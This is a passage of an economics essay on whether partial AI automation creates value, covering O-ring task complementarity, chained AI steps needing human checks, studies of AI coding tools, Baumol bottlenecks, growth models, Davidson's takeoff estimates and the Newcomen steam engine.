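The effect of automating the last task depends in practice on whether anyone would accept a slow, expensive or somewhat worse machine for it. If so, firms can phase the person out as machines improve, and Christiano is probably right that little will change at the end. If a rule requires a person, or if machines can't do the task at all until a discovery lets them do it cheaply, automating it can produce a jump. Jones and Tonetti also consider an economy in which people always have to do a few tasks. The last task is then never automated,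 and growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at the tasks they still do.

### The value of stopping at 90 percent

Christiano thinks believers in a fast takeoff must suppose that something makes weaker AI far less useful. An obvious candidate is that it leaves 10 percent of every job undone. How much this matters depends on whether the amount of work or the number of workers is fixed.

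A company that pays 100 people $80,000 a year each to do a fixed amount of work spends $8 million a year on wages. If AI does the work that takes up 90 percent of their time, and its output needs no checking, the company saves $7.2 million. Full automation would save only $800,000 more. Even AI that does 20 percent of the work saves $1.6 million. Savings rise in proportion to the share automated, so a company has good reason to buy AI long before it can do the whole job. If checking the AI's output takes 20 percent of the time people used to spend on that work, the 90 percent system still saves about $5.8 million.

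Now suppose the company keeps all 100 people and can sell everything they produce. AI that automates half of their work time doubles output, and AI that automates 90 percent multiplies it by ten. But AI that automates 99 percent multiplies it by 100, so the 90 percent system yields only a tenth as much output. Christiano's impact premise therefore fits cost savings much better than growth, although a tenfold increase in output across the economy would still be transformative.

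As with the half-price predecessor, the value of a partial system depends on how long the company can sell it before a complete one is available. If AI goes from automating 20 percent of the job to all of it in three months, the company may still be negotiating its first contract when the complete system is ready.

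## When the quality of one task depends on the others

The earlier examples assumed that tasks are separable, so the surveyor could hand over nine hours of work without affecting the tenth. In many jobs, though, tasks affect one another. A survey report that puts the boundary in the wrong place fails even if its maps are good and its prose is clear. Handing over some tasks may also give the surveyor time to do the remaining ones better. "Valuable" here means that a firm's finished work is worth more than before, after subtracting the cost of the AI.

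### Kremer's O-ring function

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer described a kind of production in which the qualities of all the tasks multiply. He named it after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If q₁ is the quality of the first task on a scale from 0 to 1, q₂ that of the second, and so on, the value of the product as a share of its maximum is

Y = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

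A quality of 0.9 can mean that a worker ruins the product one time in ten, or that the worker always takes a tenth off its value. *The O ring theory* mentions bent pins and cars with defective brakes as products that one bad stage makes useless.

If a good depends on ten tasks whose qualities multiply, and each is done at 0.9 of full quality, the good has only 0.35 of its maximum value. Perfecting nine of the tasks raises this to 0.9, and any further gain has to come from the tenth. Errors within one long task compound in the same way, but here the steps are separate tasks that a firm can divide between people and machines.

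The tasks are complements because their qualities are multiplied together. Raising one of the ten from 0.9 to 1 adds about 0.04 to the product if the other nine are at 0.9, and 0.1 if they are already perfect. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) applies the same function to whole firms by multiplying the workers' outputs, so an improvement by one worker is worth more when the others are good.

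This dependence affects who would buy a mediocre AI system. Suppose a perfect product sells for $1,000, and AI can do one of its ten tasks at a quality of 0.8, while a person manages 0.9 but costs $50 more. A firm that does the other nine tasks at 0.99 would lose about $91 in product value by switching to AI, so it keeps the person. A firm that does them at 0.8 would lose only about $13, so it buys the AI. Weak systems should therefore sell first to firms whose products are poor.

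### Giving the freed time to other tasks

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies Kremer's function to a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the others and does them better. Gans calls this the focus mechanism and gives the example of a manager who spends less time on scheduling and more on a difficult negotiation.

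*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an article in the economist Alex Imas's newsletter, explains the model's set-up. A worker has h hours, and a task given t hours has quality a × t, where a is the worker's productivity. A machine does any task at a fixed quality for a fixed rent. Quality can exceed 1 here because it measures how good the work is rather than the chance of avoiding an error.

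Suppose a job has three tasks, and output is the product of their qualities. When the worker does a task, its quality is three times the share of their time they spend on it. If they split their time evenly among all three, each task has a quality of 1, and output is 1. If a machine does one task at quality m, the worker can spend half their time on each of the other two, which raises the quality of each to 1.5, so output is 2.25 × m. If the machine does two tasks, the worker can spend all their time on the third, which raises its quality to 3, so output is 3 × m². If the machine does all three, output is m³.

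| Machine quality (m) | No tasks automated | One task | Two tasks | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1.35 | 1.08 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.25 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 4.5 | 12 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 9 | 48 | 64 |

Ignoring the machine's rent and the worker's wage, the first task is worth automating if m exceeds 0.44, the second if m exceeds 0.75, and the third if m exceeds 3.

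The first threshold favors weak systems, because the machine can raise output even if it does its task less than half as well as the person did. The other two tasks improve by more than enough to compensate. In a job with n equal tasks, the first threshold is ((n − 1)/n)^(n−1) times the person's quality. This multiple is 0.5 for two tasks and 0.39 for ten, and it never falls below about 0.37. In a job with only one task, nothing else can improve, so the machine has to match the person.

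These low thresholds depend on the assumption that doubling the time spent on a task doubles its quality. If quality grew with the square root of time, the first threshold in the three-task job would be 0.67. If extra time made no difference, it would be 1. A lawyer may well plan a better case with twice as many hours, but someone who has proofread a contract twice will find few new mistakes on a third reading. In jobs where extra time doesn't help, a weak machine lowers the quality of the product because the time it frees doesn't improve the other tasks.

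The third threshold is high because the person now spends all day on the last task and does it three times as well as before. When m is 2, the machine does every task twice as well as the person originally did, but output is 12 with the person and 8 without. If the original output was worth $100, the person now adds $400, so the firm gains from dismissing them only if their wage is above $400.

Partial automation can therefore raise workers' income in Gans and Goldfarb's model. In this example, though, income peaks at $400. The person adds less as m rises above 2, and nothing once m reaches 3.

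### Why use can jump when the machine improves smoothly

Gans expects bundled adoption, in which firms automate several tasks at once. This can occur in the O-ring model even if the machine's quality improves smoothly. In the three-task job, it doesn't occur if the machine is free, because the firm automates one task when quality reaches 0.44 and another at 0.75, but it can occur if the firm has to pay for the machine.

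Suppose the original output is worth $100 and the machine costs $200 for each task it does. Automating one task is more profitable than automating none if $225 × m − $200 is more than $100, which requires m to exceed 1.33. Automating two is more profitable than automating none if $300 × m² − $400 is more than $100, which requires m to exceed only 1.29. So the firm automates nothing until m reaches 1.29, then automates two tasks at once, and output rises fivefold.

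The firm automates both tasks at once if, when automation first becomes profitable, automating the second task adds more to output than automating the first. In this example, that requires a rent above about $176 per task. At a lower rent, the firm automates one task first and the other later. Cheap AI should therefore spread through a job more gradually than expensive AI of the same quality.

As in Jones and Tonetti's model, the switch itself adds nothing to the firm's profit, which at a quality of 1.29 is $100 after rent either way. But the developer's revenue from this customer jumps from nothing to $400. Just before the switch, this customer wouldn't buy the machine even though it was better than the person at every task.

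Wages are another reason for sudden adoption. The article in Imas's newsletter gives the example of a task that costs $10 million to automate. The firm saves the whole wage if this is the only task a worker still does, but if 19 others remain, it still has to employ someone to do them. The article therefore predicts that firms will invest more in automating jobs with few tasks, such as long-haul truck driving, than in automating management consulting, which it divides into at least seven or eight tasks. A reader commented beneath the article that, for complicated jobs, firms may wait until others have automated 19 of the 20 tasks and then suddenly replace the whole job.

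The three-task example shows why that might not happen. By the time only one task is left, the worker may be doing it so well that the machine can't compete. The firm compares the wage with what the focused worker adds, so a worker who adds $400 for a wage of $80 is fairly safe. This protection depends on the last task improving when the worker gives it more attention.

### Chains of steps

The order of tasks matters too, because people have to check AI's work and pass it on. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model a job as a sequence of required steps. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result. AI can also do several consecutive steps, which they call a chain, with the person checking only the last.

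The paper's example is a data scientist who defines a business question, finds the data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents the findings. If AI finds the data, runs the analysis and writes the draft in response to a single request, the data scientist checks only the draft. The amount of checking therefore doesn't grow with the number of steps in the chain.

If each attempt takes t minutes of a person's time to request and check, and AI completes the steps with independent probabilities q₁ to qₖ, the expected human time for the chain is

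t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₖ),

because the person repeats the request until every step succeeds.

A firm can save time by giving AI a step that a person does faster, because stopping for the person would require an extra check. Suppose the first and third steps of a job each take a person 30 minutes, and the second takes 8. AI succeeds 90 percent of the time at the first and third and 80 percent at the second. Each attempt takes 10 minutes to request and check, whether it covers one step or all three, and failed attempts are repeated. On its own, the second step would take an average of 12.5 minutes with AI, compared with the person's 8. But if the person does that step and AI does the other two, each with its own check, the job takes an average of 30.2 minutes of human time. If AI does all three as a chain with one check at the end, the average is 15.4 minutes.

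Two jobs can therefore have the same share of tasks suited to AI and gain different amounts from it. Suppose AI can do two of a job's four steps, each with a 90 percent chance of success and 10 minutes of human time per attempt. Together the two steps take 12.3 minutes of human time if they are adjacent and done as a chain, but 22.2 minutes if a step that only a person can do separates them.

Automating a chain of steps can also reduce the number of hand-overs between workers. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* points out that when firms split tasks among workers, each worker who takes over has to reconstruct what the previous one did. If AI does the steps on both sides of a hand-over, the firm may be able to merge or redraw the jobs.

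Like the O-ring model, the chain model can turn smooth improvement in AI into sudden use. Suppose a job has three steps that each take a person 15 minutes, and AI has the same success rate at every step. Each AI attempt takes 10 minutes to request and check, however many steps it covers. Giving AI a single step saves time only when its success rate is above 67 percent. But giving it a chain of two saves time from about 58 percent, and giving it all three becomes the best choice at about 63 percent. An improvement from 40 to 57 percent therefore saves the firm no time, while the next six points take it from using no AI to using AI for the whole job. At 63 percent, human time has fallen only from 45 minutes to 40, and it takes a success rate of 90 percent to bring it down to 14.

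This assumes that checking the last step takes the same effort whatever came before it, and that the check catches every failure. That seems optimistic. A report based on the wrong data can read as well as one based on the right data, so a careful checker may have to look at the earlier steps too. In the 15.4-minute example, if requesting and checking the whole chain took 20 minutes instead of 10, the job would take 30.9 minutes, and the firm would do slightly better to keep the steps separate.

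Demirer and his co-authors tested the model by combining ratings of which tasks AI can do with Anthropic's data on what people use its AI for. They took the order of tasks from business processes documented by practitioners, and also had a language model put the tasks of many occupations in sequence. AI did both of two neighbouring steps far more often than would be expected by chance. It was also more likely to do a given kind of step in jobs where it did the steps around it. Among jobs with the same share of steps suitable for AI, those in which these steps were scattered used AI for fewer of them.

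These patterns fit the model, but neighbouring steps also tend to involve the same software, data and people, which could make AI convenient for all of them even if it saved no checks. Comparing similar steps in different jobs only partly solves this problem. The data also show only where people use AI, not how much time or money it saves them.

### Code written and software released

Bottlenecks between tasks are easiest to study in software, because developers leave records at every stage. They save related changes as a "commit", submit finished changes for colleagues to review as a "pull request", and package the software as a release. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They compared each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier,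 when fewer people had such tools.

| Measure | Level after adopting all three generations of AI tools, relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The three generations of AI coding tools are autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. Commits rose by 180 percent with all three, but releases rose by only 30 percent.

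The study explains the difference with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with fresh effort, such as reviewing. How far a gain carries over depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which says how easily one input replaces the other. Below 1, the scarce input limits output. If the input from the earlier stage grows by a factor A while human effort stays the same, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

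[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ is the percentage by which the stage's output would rise if the input from the earlier stage rose by 1 percent. The pattern of gains fits an elasticity of about 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is 0.5, a 2.8-fold increase in the input raises the next stage's output by 24 percent, and an unlimited increase raises it by only 26 percent. With these numbers, better code-writing AI would add almost nothing until the next stage changed.

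A tool that helps near the end of the process can therefore be worth more than a much more impressive one that helps at the beginning. One of the sharpest drops in the table is between pull requests and projects, which is where the AI tools stop doing any of the work, according to the study. This favours the bottleneck explanation.

But the figure of 0.25 comes from a model that already assumes scarce human effort causes the fading gains, so it can't rule out other causes. A developer can do much more work on one project without joining another, and a single release can contain twice as many improvements as before. Some of the added code may be useless or belong to unfinished software. Adopters also chose when to start using AI, perhaps because they had a busy project ahead. However, the study compared them with similarly active developers and found no difference in trends before adoption.

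The study also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four, and more of the new apps fail to find even a modest audience. The added apps may be poor, in which case AI has produced little of value there. Or people may need time to discover them, and then the limit is how quickly customers find apps, not the developers' remaining tasks. Demirer, Musolff and Yang can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

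A 30 percent rise in releases can still make the tools well worth buying. If a developer's work is worth $10,000 a month and its value rises in proportion to releases, the tools add $3,000 a month, probably far more than they cost. The fading matters more for predicting how AI will affect the economy than for deciding whether to buy the tools.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows one software company through a similar change. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline.

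Not all of that increase came from AI. When He and colleagues compared developers with colleagues in the same months, their main estimate was a gain of 1.46 times at the April 2026 level of use. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted AI, gave gains of about 14 and 18 percent, neither clearly different from zero. The researchers think these methods understate a benefit that grows with practice.

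The developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But the study didn't measure the value of the added code or count releases. It covers the middle of the process, where the GitHub study also found large gains, so it doesn't contradict the GitHub results.

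It does show a bottleneck forming in code review. Pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of developers reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so the average reviewer had about twice as many. In the O-ring model, people freed from writing code have more time to review it and do it better. Here they had more to review and looked less closely. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 percent.

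The company mostly got around the code review bottleneck by automating reviews. The share of pull requests reviewed by AI rose from about 19 percent to about 84 percent. This resembles the chain model, in which a step goes to AI because AI already does the one before it. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It is weaker evidence that the automated reviews are as good as human ones, because the reversal rate doesn't capture security holes, outages or code that will be hard to maintain.

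The gain was also larger in newer code. Adopting AI raised a developer's pull requests by about 44 percent in code collections created since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, where the estimate could be due to chance. This may be because older code is so entangled that a change in one place affects many others. But the newer collections also use more modern technology, and the study couldn't separate the two explanations.

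### When interdependence delays early value

How much a firm gains from a weak AI system depends a good deal on whether it can move people to the tasks that limit output once the AI is in use. Suppose five developers together write 80 changes a week, and one reviewer can check up to 100. AI doubles what the developers write to 160 changes, but the team can finish only the 100 that the reviewer can check, a gain of 25 percent. If one developer switches to reviewing, the other four write 128 changes with the same AI and the two reviewers can check them all, which raises the gain to 60 percent.

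The formula behind the 0.25 estimate holds human effort at the later stages fixed, as in the first of these two cases. Demirer, Musolff and Yang call this a significant simplification, since developers will shift their effort in response to AI. Gains in finished software could therefore grow without the tools improving, as long as the people who used to write code can do the work at the later stages. If the last stage requires a licence or years of experience, most of them can't do it, and the early gain stays small.

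AI can also make other people's work harder. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2021), in *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change*, argue that a firm's decisions vary more when it bases them on AI predictions, which causes problems if decisions in different parts of the organisation interact. A shop that always orders 100 loaves is easy to supply. If it uses AI to predict demand, it might order 60 on Monday and 150 on Tuesday, which may waste less bread, but only if the bakery can keep up. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb find that this variation matters less in a modular organisation, where tasks don't depend on one another. Otherwise the firm may have to reorganise before it profits from the system.

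Interdependence between tasks helps weak AI most in jobs with many tasks, when the person has better uses for the time saved and can easily check whether the AI's work is good enough. For example, an AI system that only takes notes for a doctor can be valuable early. Interdependence helps least when one poorly done task ruins the product, or when people at a later stage are already working at full capacity.

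As with other thresholds, sudden changes inside individual firms can still add up to a gradual rise in value, unless many jobs need the same ability that AI still lacks. Checking may be such an ability, since it limits how long chains can be and was the stage that became overloaded at the company He and colleagues studied. If AI became good enough to check its own work, many firms could extend its use at about the same time.

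## Partial automation of a whole economy

Even if AI learned to check its own work and every firm used more of it, the economy might not grow much faster. Industries depend on one another, as tasks within a firm do, so a slow industry can hold back the rest. "Valuable" here means transformative, on the scale of the industrial revolution or at least enough to meet Christiano's standard of economic output doubling in four years.

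### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that the industries whose productivity grows fastest, such as farming and manufacturing, often come to make up a smaller share of the economy. Their products get cheaper, but people want only so much of them, so people spend more of their income on things that are still expensive. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives the example of televisions and food, which are poor substitutes for health care and education. Those services still take a great deal of labor, so their relative prices have risen. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it slows growth because the fast-improving industries make up a shrinking share of the economy.

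Computers show the same pattern. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. But Jones and Tonetti point out that the share of American business income that goes to computing equipment rose only from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3 percent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper.

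Aghion, Jones and Jones apply Baumol's idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They argue that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

### When a share of tasks becomes free

Their model treats the economy as a large number of tasks. A worker can produce one unit of any task, and once engineers have automated a task, a unit of machine capacity can do the same. If Xᵢ is the amount of task i, total output is

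Y = [average of Xᵢ^ρ over all tasks]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (s − 1)/s

and s is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When s is below 1, the tasks are complements and ρ is negative. If the number of tasks is scaled to 1, a workforce of L spread evenly over them produces L units of each, and output is L.

Now let machines take over a share b of the tasks. If machine capacity K spreads evenly over those tasks and all the workers move to the others, output becomes

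Y = [b × (K/b)^ρ + (1 − b) × (L/(1 − b))^ρ]^(1/ρ).

In the limiting case, machine work is free and K grows without limit. Because ρ is negative, the first term then shrinks to zero. Since 1/ρ − 1 equals 1/(s − 1), what remains is

Y = L × (1 − b)^(1/(s − 1)).

If workers can't leave the tasks that machines have taken over, each remaining task still gets only L units, and output is L × (1 − b)^(s/(s − 1)). Jones and Tonetti use versions of both formulas. They set s at 0.3 because the studies they cite put the elasticity between capital and labor at roughly 0.3 to 0.7, and they argue that the elasticity between tasks should be no higher.

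The table gives output as a multiple of its level before automation.

| Share of tasks that become free | Workers move, s near 0 | Workers move, s = 0.3 | Workers move, s = 0.5 | Workers stay, s near 0 | Workers stay, s = 0.3 | Workers stay, s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 1 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | 100 | 1 | 2.7 | 10 |
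| 99% | 100 | 720 | 10,000 | 1 | 7.2 | 100 |

When s is near 0, the economy needs its tasks in fixed proportions, as a car needs four wheels and one body. Extra wheels don't produce more cars unless somebody also makes more bodies. If 90 percent of tasks become free, output doesn't rise until workers move to the remaining 10 percent. If they all move, ten times as many people do each remaining task, and output rises tenfold.

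When s is 0.5, the free products can partly replace the scarce ones, which raises output tenfold. Moving the displaced workers to the remaining tasks raises it tenfold again. This second gain is the same at every elasticity, but it depends on how many workers can move. If only one in nine found useful work in the remaining tasks, the move would only double output.

In this model, AI can therefore be transformative well before it does every task. If workers can move freely between tasks, output doubles when about 38 percent of tasks become free at an elasticity of 0.3, or 29 percent at 0.5. If workers can't move, doubling output takes 80 percent at 0.3 and 50 percent at 0.5. If they can't move and the elasticity is near 0, nearly all tasks must become free before output doubles.

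Equipment and buildings also have to be moved or added to. Jones and Tonetti consider what would happen if AI did all cognitive work with infinite productivity, assuming that such work earns about a third of GDP. With s at 0.3 and everything else unchanged, output would rise by only 19 percent (they report 18), or about nine years of growth at 2 percent. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports the same 19 percent from a newer article by Jones, but for AI that replaces half of all inputs. The formula gives that result only if s is 0.2.

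Output would rise further if the office workers moved into physical work. Suppose physical work and capital each earn another third of GDP, and all the office workers take up physical work and do it as well as the people already there. The physical workforce would double, and output would rise by 48 percent instead of 19, even with everyone sharing the same trucks, kitchens and hospital wards. If the capital also doubled, output would rise by 138 percent. An accountant can't become an electrician in a month, and a new hospital takes years to build, so the early gains would probably be nearer the low end.

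### A limited supply of machines

The assumption that machine work is free is extreme, because AI runs on chips and electricity. Aghion and colleagues point out that automating more tasks also leaves less of the existing machine capacity for each one. In their model, automation raises output only if each automated task gets more machine capacity than each remaining task gets labor.

The next table assumes that machines can do 90 percent of tasks, that s is 0.5 and that workers can move. Machine capacity is measured in multiples of the existing workforce, so machines with a capacity of 2 could do the work of twice as many workers. Output and the value of an extra worker are both set to 1 before automation.

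| Machine capacity | Output | Value of an extra worker | Output if machines could do every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 9 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 81 | 50 | 25 | 82 |
| 729 | 90 | 81 | 730 |
| No limit | 100 | 100 | No limit |

Raising output tenfold takes machines equal to nine workforces. Raising it 50-fold, halfway to the ceiling of 100, takes 81 workforces, and raising it 90-fold takes 729. While machines are few, workers still do some of the automatable tasks, and the tenth of tasks that machines can't do hardly limits output, but it becomes a bottleneck once machines are plentiful.

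*Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021) analyses this change with a model of production in two complementary steps. People and machines can replace each other within a step, but under partial automation only people can do the second. At first, an extra machine does the same work as an extra person, so the two are substitutes. Once machines have taken over the whole first step, all the people work on the second, and people and machines become complements. More machines then raise wages and labor's share of income, while output approaches an upper limit.

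If machines can do the second step too, the ceiling disappears and people and machines eventually become substitutes again. In the row with 81 workforces of machines, output would rise from 50 to 82, but the value of an extra worker would fall from 25 to 1. Growiec finds that when people can choose how much to work, better machines increase employment under partial automation and reduce it under full automation. He illustrates this with the photography industry, where Kodak automated a good deal and still employed 145,300 people at its peak. By contrast, Instagram was founded by 15 people and was worth over a billion dollars two years later.

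This is weaker support than it seems for Yudkowsky's view that value arrives at the end, because firms would usually bring in poor machines before good ones, as with the last task in a single job. In the 81-workforce economy, human work is the bottleneck, so moving a machine to the last tenth of tasks would be worthwhile even if it did them only one-fiftieth as well as a person.

The economist Pascual Restrepo calls a task a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires either an unlimited amount of the task or an unlimited rise in the value of doing a little more of it, according to *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025). The paper argues that people could keep some bottleneck work if computing power is finite and automating the work costs enough. With unlimited computing power, people keep it only if machines can never do some essential physical task. Full automation still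 leaves other limits. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) expects physical capital, such as chips and robots, to become the new bottleneck, possibly after a temporary surge in AI's share of income.

### How fast the weak links disappear

Economists use the term "weak links" for tasks that hold back the rest of production. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) accepts that AI may speed up growth, but expects large gains only after AI has automated the vast majority of weak links. He notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but a person must still decide which matrix to invert.

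If that is right, adding new tasks matters more than getting better at old ones. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if machines had improved as they did after 1950 but had never taken on new tasks, American business would have lost at least 87 percent of its growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labor and capital combined) up to 2023. With an elasticity of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the figure is 57 percent. Both figures depend on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks firms had automated in each year, a measurement that Jones and Tonetti call heroic. This suggests that a mediocre AI system that can take on new kinds of work may do more for growth than an excellent one limited to work that machines already do.

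Jones and Tonetti also simulate a future in which automation speeds up research, which in turn speeds up automation. In their slower scenario, machines improve relative to people as fast as they have across American business. Growth then reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. For 75 years it makes no visible difference whether AI will eventually do every task or never do the last 3 percent.

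In the faster scenario, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Incomes become infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. In practice, this means growth would speed up until something outside the model stopped it. In Jones and Tonetti's one-equation approximation of this scenario, output nearly triples in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff is slow in Christiano's sense. Machines would be doing nearly every task by then, but the nearly 10 percent growth in 2040 would come from partial automation.

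Their forecasts are much lower than those of many people in AI. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links. The blogger Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040 because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. This view is compatible with the production function, which gives the output for each share of automated tasks but not the date when AI reaches that share.

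Bottlenecks also attract investment. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models AI that improves at a task as it gathers data from doing it. When tasks are complements, capital flows disproportionately to those with little data, and automation keeps spreading. If developers invest this way, bottlenecks should disappear faster than past trends suggest.

But checking AI output may be harder to automate than other tasks. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the true limit on growth is the cost of having people verify what AI produces, a cost that many models leave out. If a society uses far more AI workers than it can supervise, its recorded output may be worth less than it appears. In the growth formula, a task therefore isn't fully automated while a person still has to approve the result.

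### Davidson's measure of takeoff

In his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson measured takeoff from 20 to 100 percent of cognitive tasks. He counted a task only if AI could "readily" do it, meaning that organizations would find it profitable to switch to AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. There also had to be enough computing power to replace everyone doing the task.

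Davidson's starting point was AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, a level at which he thought it would matter economically without yet having transformed the world. World output was about $100 trillion a year, and workers earned about half of it. He took a fifth of those earnings, roughly $10 trillion, as the yearly value of AI at the starting point if people used it wherever it was profitable. By the same method, he judged that the AI of the time could readily automate less than 1 percent of them.

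To estimate the time between the two levels, he measured AI progress in effective compute, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. His best guess was that full automation needed 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20 percent automation, though he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times as much was plausible. If effective compute roughly tripled each year, as in his simplest model, a 10,000-fold increase would take about eight years.

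A fuller model of investment, with more bottlenecks, lengthened this to about 12 years. But when Davidson let partly capable AI speed up research on software and chips, and raise spending on training, the time fell to about five years. Across many runs with different assumptions, the median was 2.9 years. The time was less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the runs and more than 12.5 in another tenth. His personal estimates had nearly the same median but a wider range, from 0.3 to 20 years, partly because the model did not include delays in deploying AI.

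Later modeling puts more emphasis on the conditions for very fast growth. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), growth in a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes the conditions in Davidson's 2026 work on automating AI research as demanding, and concludes from the recent models that forecasts of output after AGI are extremely sensitive to their assumptions. The three-year median is therefore best read as the result of one set of 2023 assumptions.

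### How little time a short gap leaves

Davidson's measure counts what AI could do, but output depends on what people use it for. A system that could automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks might be worth $10 trillion a year if firms used it fully. If they achieved 5 percent of that value in the first year, the system would add $500 billion, which would be a large sum for its developers but only 0.5 percent of world output.

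If firms take time to adopt each new ability and AI improves fast enough, they will use AI for far fewer tasks than it can do. The table shows how many cognitive tasks firms have handed over to AI when it becomes able to do them all, assuming the share it can do rises evenly from 20 to 100 percent.

| Time from 20 to 100 percent | Position among Davidson's runs | Tasks handed over, with a one-year delay | Tasks handed over, with a two-year delay |
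|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 years | 10th percentile | Under 20% | Under 20% |
| 2.9 years | Median | 72% | 45% |
| 7.6 years | 80th percentile | 89% | 79% |
| 12.5 years | 90th percentile | 94% | 87% |

Suppose cognitive tasks make up half of all tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks, s, is 0.3. Automating 45 percent of cognitive tasks would then raise output by 44 percent if displaced workers could move freely to other tasks and by 11 percent if they could not move, even with unlimited machine capacity. With a one-year delay, the gains would be 90 and 21 percent. In all four cases, output would less than double before AI could do all cognitive work.

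A short gap also makes the lower figures more likely, because people have less time to retrain and firms have less time to build. In the median run, partial systems could earn their developers enormous sums without transforming the economy before full automation arrived. In the slowest tenth of runs, the gap would last more than a decade, which is probably long enough for many workers to change occupations.

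These delays affect partial systems least when they are used for AI research, since a laboratory can use its own model without waiting for customers. Davidson also thought research would probably be easier to automate than the rest of the economy. The median time from 20 to 100 percent was longer for tasks in software and hardware research, at 4.3 years, because AI would reach 20 percent sooner. But the more useful partial systems are in research, the sooner more capable systems would replace them, leaving them less time to affect the rest of the economy.

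## Earlier technologies that automated part of the work

A partial AI system may have only a few years to earn back its cost before a better one replaces it. Many earlier machines had decades to do so, so their sales show more clearly whether anyone wanted a weak version. "Valuable" here means that a machine was worth its cost to its buyer.

### A wasteful steam engine

Water seeped constantly into Britain's coal mines, and pumping it out was expensive. Merchants and Mechanics' *The Steam Engine* (2018) mentions a colliery in Warwickshire that used 500 horses to do this. Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger, designed an engine to replace them. The first working engine started running near Dudley Castle in 1712, according to EBSCO's *Steam Engine is Developed*.

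In Newcomen's engine, steam filled a cylinder and then condensed, leaving a partial vacuum, and the pressure of the outside air pushed the piston down. Technics History's *The Triumvirate* (2021) explains that the engine used so much fuel because the cylinder cooled each time and had to be reheated for the next stroke. Merchants and Mechanics puts the early engines at 45 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour and later ones at 30. At the early rate, a five-horsepower engine running day and night would burn about 2.4 tons a day, which would cost 24 shillings if coal were 10 shillings a ton. But about half of all Newcomen engines were at coal mines, where fuel was almost free because the mines could burn coal they couldn't sell.

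The early engines were also unreliable. One near Leeds lasted only about four years, and Newcomen spent much of that time repairing it, according to The Hopkin Thomas Project's *The Newcomen Engine*. It ran slower automatically than with a person working the controls, making 12 strokes a minute instead of 15.

James Watt's engine, which reached customers in 1776, roughly doubled fuel efficiency. This mattered a great deal in Cornwall, where the tin and copper mines had to bring in coal by sea. Within six years of the first Watt engine there, Watt said that only one Newcomen engine remained in the county. At a colliery with free fuel, the same improvement saved very little. By 1776, Newcomen's design had been selling for more than sixty years, mostly to customers who could ignore its worst fault, its heavy use of fuel.

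### The power loom

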